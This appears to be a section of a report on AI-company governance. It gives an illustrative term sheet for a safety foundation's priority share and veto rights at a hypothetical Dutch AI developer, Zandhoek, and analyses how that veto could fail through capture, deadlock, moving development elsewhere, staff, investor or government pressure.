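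The terms below are for Zandhoek as an unlisted NV. The amounts and periods are illustrative.

| Term | Provision |
| --- | --- |
| Share | One priority share, held by Stichting Veiligheidsbeleid Zandhoek (the foundation). Not transferable. Fixed dividend of 1% of nominal value. The company cannot cancel it without the foundation's consent. |
| Foundation's purpose | To limit the risk of catastrophic harm from Zandhoek's models by guarding the safety policy and approving better rules, even where this reduces profits. |
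| Duties in the articles | Zandhoek publishes a safety policy, complies with it, and does not train or release a model above a threshold until the required safeguards work. |
| Consent to policy changes | Required for every change except one that only adds restrictions. The foundation decides which changes qualify. |
| Consent to models | Required for training, release, transfer or large-scale internal use if the evaluator cannot rule out that the model crosses a threshold, a required safeguard is not working, or Zandhoek wants to use an exception. |
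| Consent to restructuring | Required for amending the articles, merger, division, conversion, moving abroad or dissolution, and for moving models, research teams or main computing contracts outside the group. Also applies to decisions at subsidiaries. |
| Foundation's board | Five directors. The board chooses two; a science academy, a technical university and an insurers' association choose one each. Four-year terms, renewable once. No financial interest in an AI developer. No work for Zandhoek for two years before or after. |
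| Information | Unredacted risk reports, raw test results, access to models before release, notice of incidents within 48 hours, and confidential contact with employees. |
| Money | €25 million at the start, topped up every January. No release that needs consent while a payment is late. |
| Deadlines | Ten working days for policy changes, twenty for models, one extension of twenty. Silence counts as refusal. Two directors together may grant one 30-day waiver in an emergency. |
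| Reasons | The foundation publishes its reasons within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. |
| Disputes | An independent expert settles disagreements about test results in fifteen working days. The foundation alone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may request an inquiry by the Enterprise Chamber. |
| Updating | Joint review every two years. A replacement rule must protect at least as well against the same danger. |
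| Replacing directors | 80% of the votes at two general meetings at least a year apart. The three outside bodies fill the empty seats. Nobody can override a refusal. |

A founder should put these terms in place before the first large investment. Variant advises adopting the easier protections at incorporation and writing down in advance when the heavier ones will begin, for example at a financing round or when a model reaches a certain capability. Delaying the heavier protections makes it easier to raise money, but the board can still change its mind before they begin. At Zandhoek, the share and the consent rights should exist from the start, and only the foundation's full staff and reserve should wait.

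### How the veto could fail

If the foundation were captured, it would probably be through shared careers and information. Its staff will come from a small field in which Zandhoek is a large employer, and they may think as Zandhoek's researchers do. Signs of capture include the foundation approving models before its own testers have reported, and its directors and staff regularly moving to Zandhoek when their cooling-off period ends.

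Deadlock is likely if the two sides disagree about what a test means, or if the foundation asks for more certainty than any test can give. Zandhoek might then submit the same model repeatedly with small changes. The expert provided for in the term sheet can settle whether a model passed a test, but no expert can settle how much risk is acceptable. The warning signs are repeated extensions and resubmissions, and an expert's post that stays vacant because the parties cannot agree on whom to appoint.

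The company could also avoid the veto by moving model development to another entity. Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection in 2024, and Variant describes the public benefit corporation they left as a shell with a mission. Zandhoek's articles can bind its subsidiaries, but not a partner that trains the next model with Zandhoek's former researchers. Houthoff describes a "crown jewel" foundation, which holds a valuable asset so that nobody can sell it, while the company keeps the economic benefit. A foundation could hold Zandhoek's models this way, though an old model loses its value once somebody else has trained a better one. A rising share of computing contracts, research hires or licence income in companies not bound by the articles would be a sign that development is moving.

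Staff may leave even if the company keeps its models. If the foundation's refusal delays a share sale in which employees expected to cash in, they have a personal reason to side with management, and a credible threat to resign together could force the foundation to give way. A large employee share sale scheduled just after a foundation decision is an early sign of this risk, while petitions and matching offers from a competitor appear later. Safety researchers may instead leave because the foundation approves too much, so it should interview everyone who resigns from a safety team.

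Investors can put pressure on the foundation without a vote. thezvi puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. He also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their successors. If a foundation blocked such a model, investors would tell it that it was destroying the company. Signs of this pressure include a financing or computing contract that requires a release by a certain date, or cash reserves too small for the company to survive one refusal. Zandhoek can reduce the pressure by warning investors before they buy, as Anthropic did when, according to NDTV Profit, it said that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

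A government may want a model released for its armed forces, or withheld from another country. Giving the state the share would not solve this. The R Street Institute, an American think tank critical of state shareholdings, describes how the French government used its stake in the carmaker Renault to override the board in 2015. A private foundation is less exposed to political pressure, but its directors are citizens of some country, and Zandhoek depends on permits and public contracts. If the foundation changes its position after an unpublished meeting with officials, or stops giving reasons on grounds of national security, it may no longer be deciding for itself. Directors from several countries and a public record of meetings would make such pressure easier to detect, but could not stop a government from changing the law.
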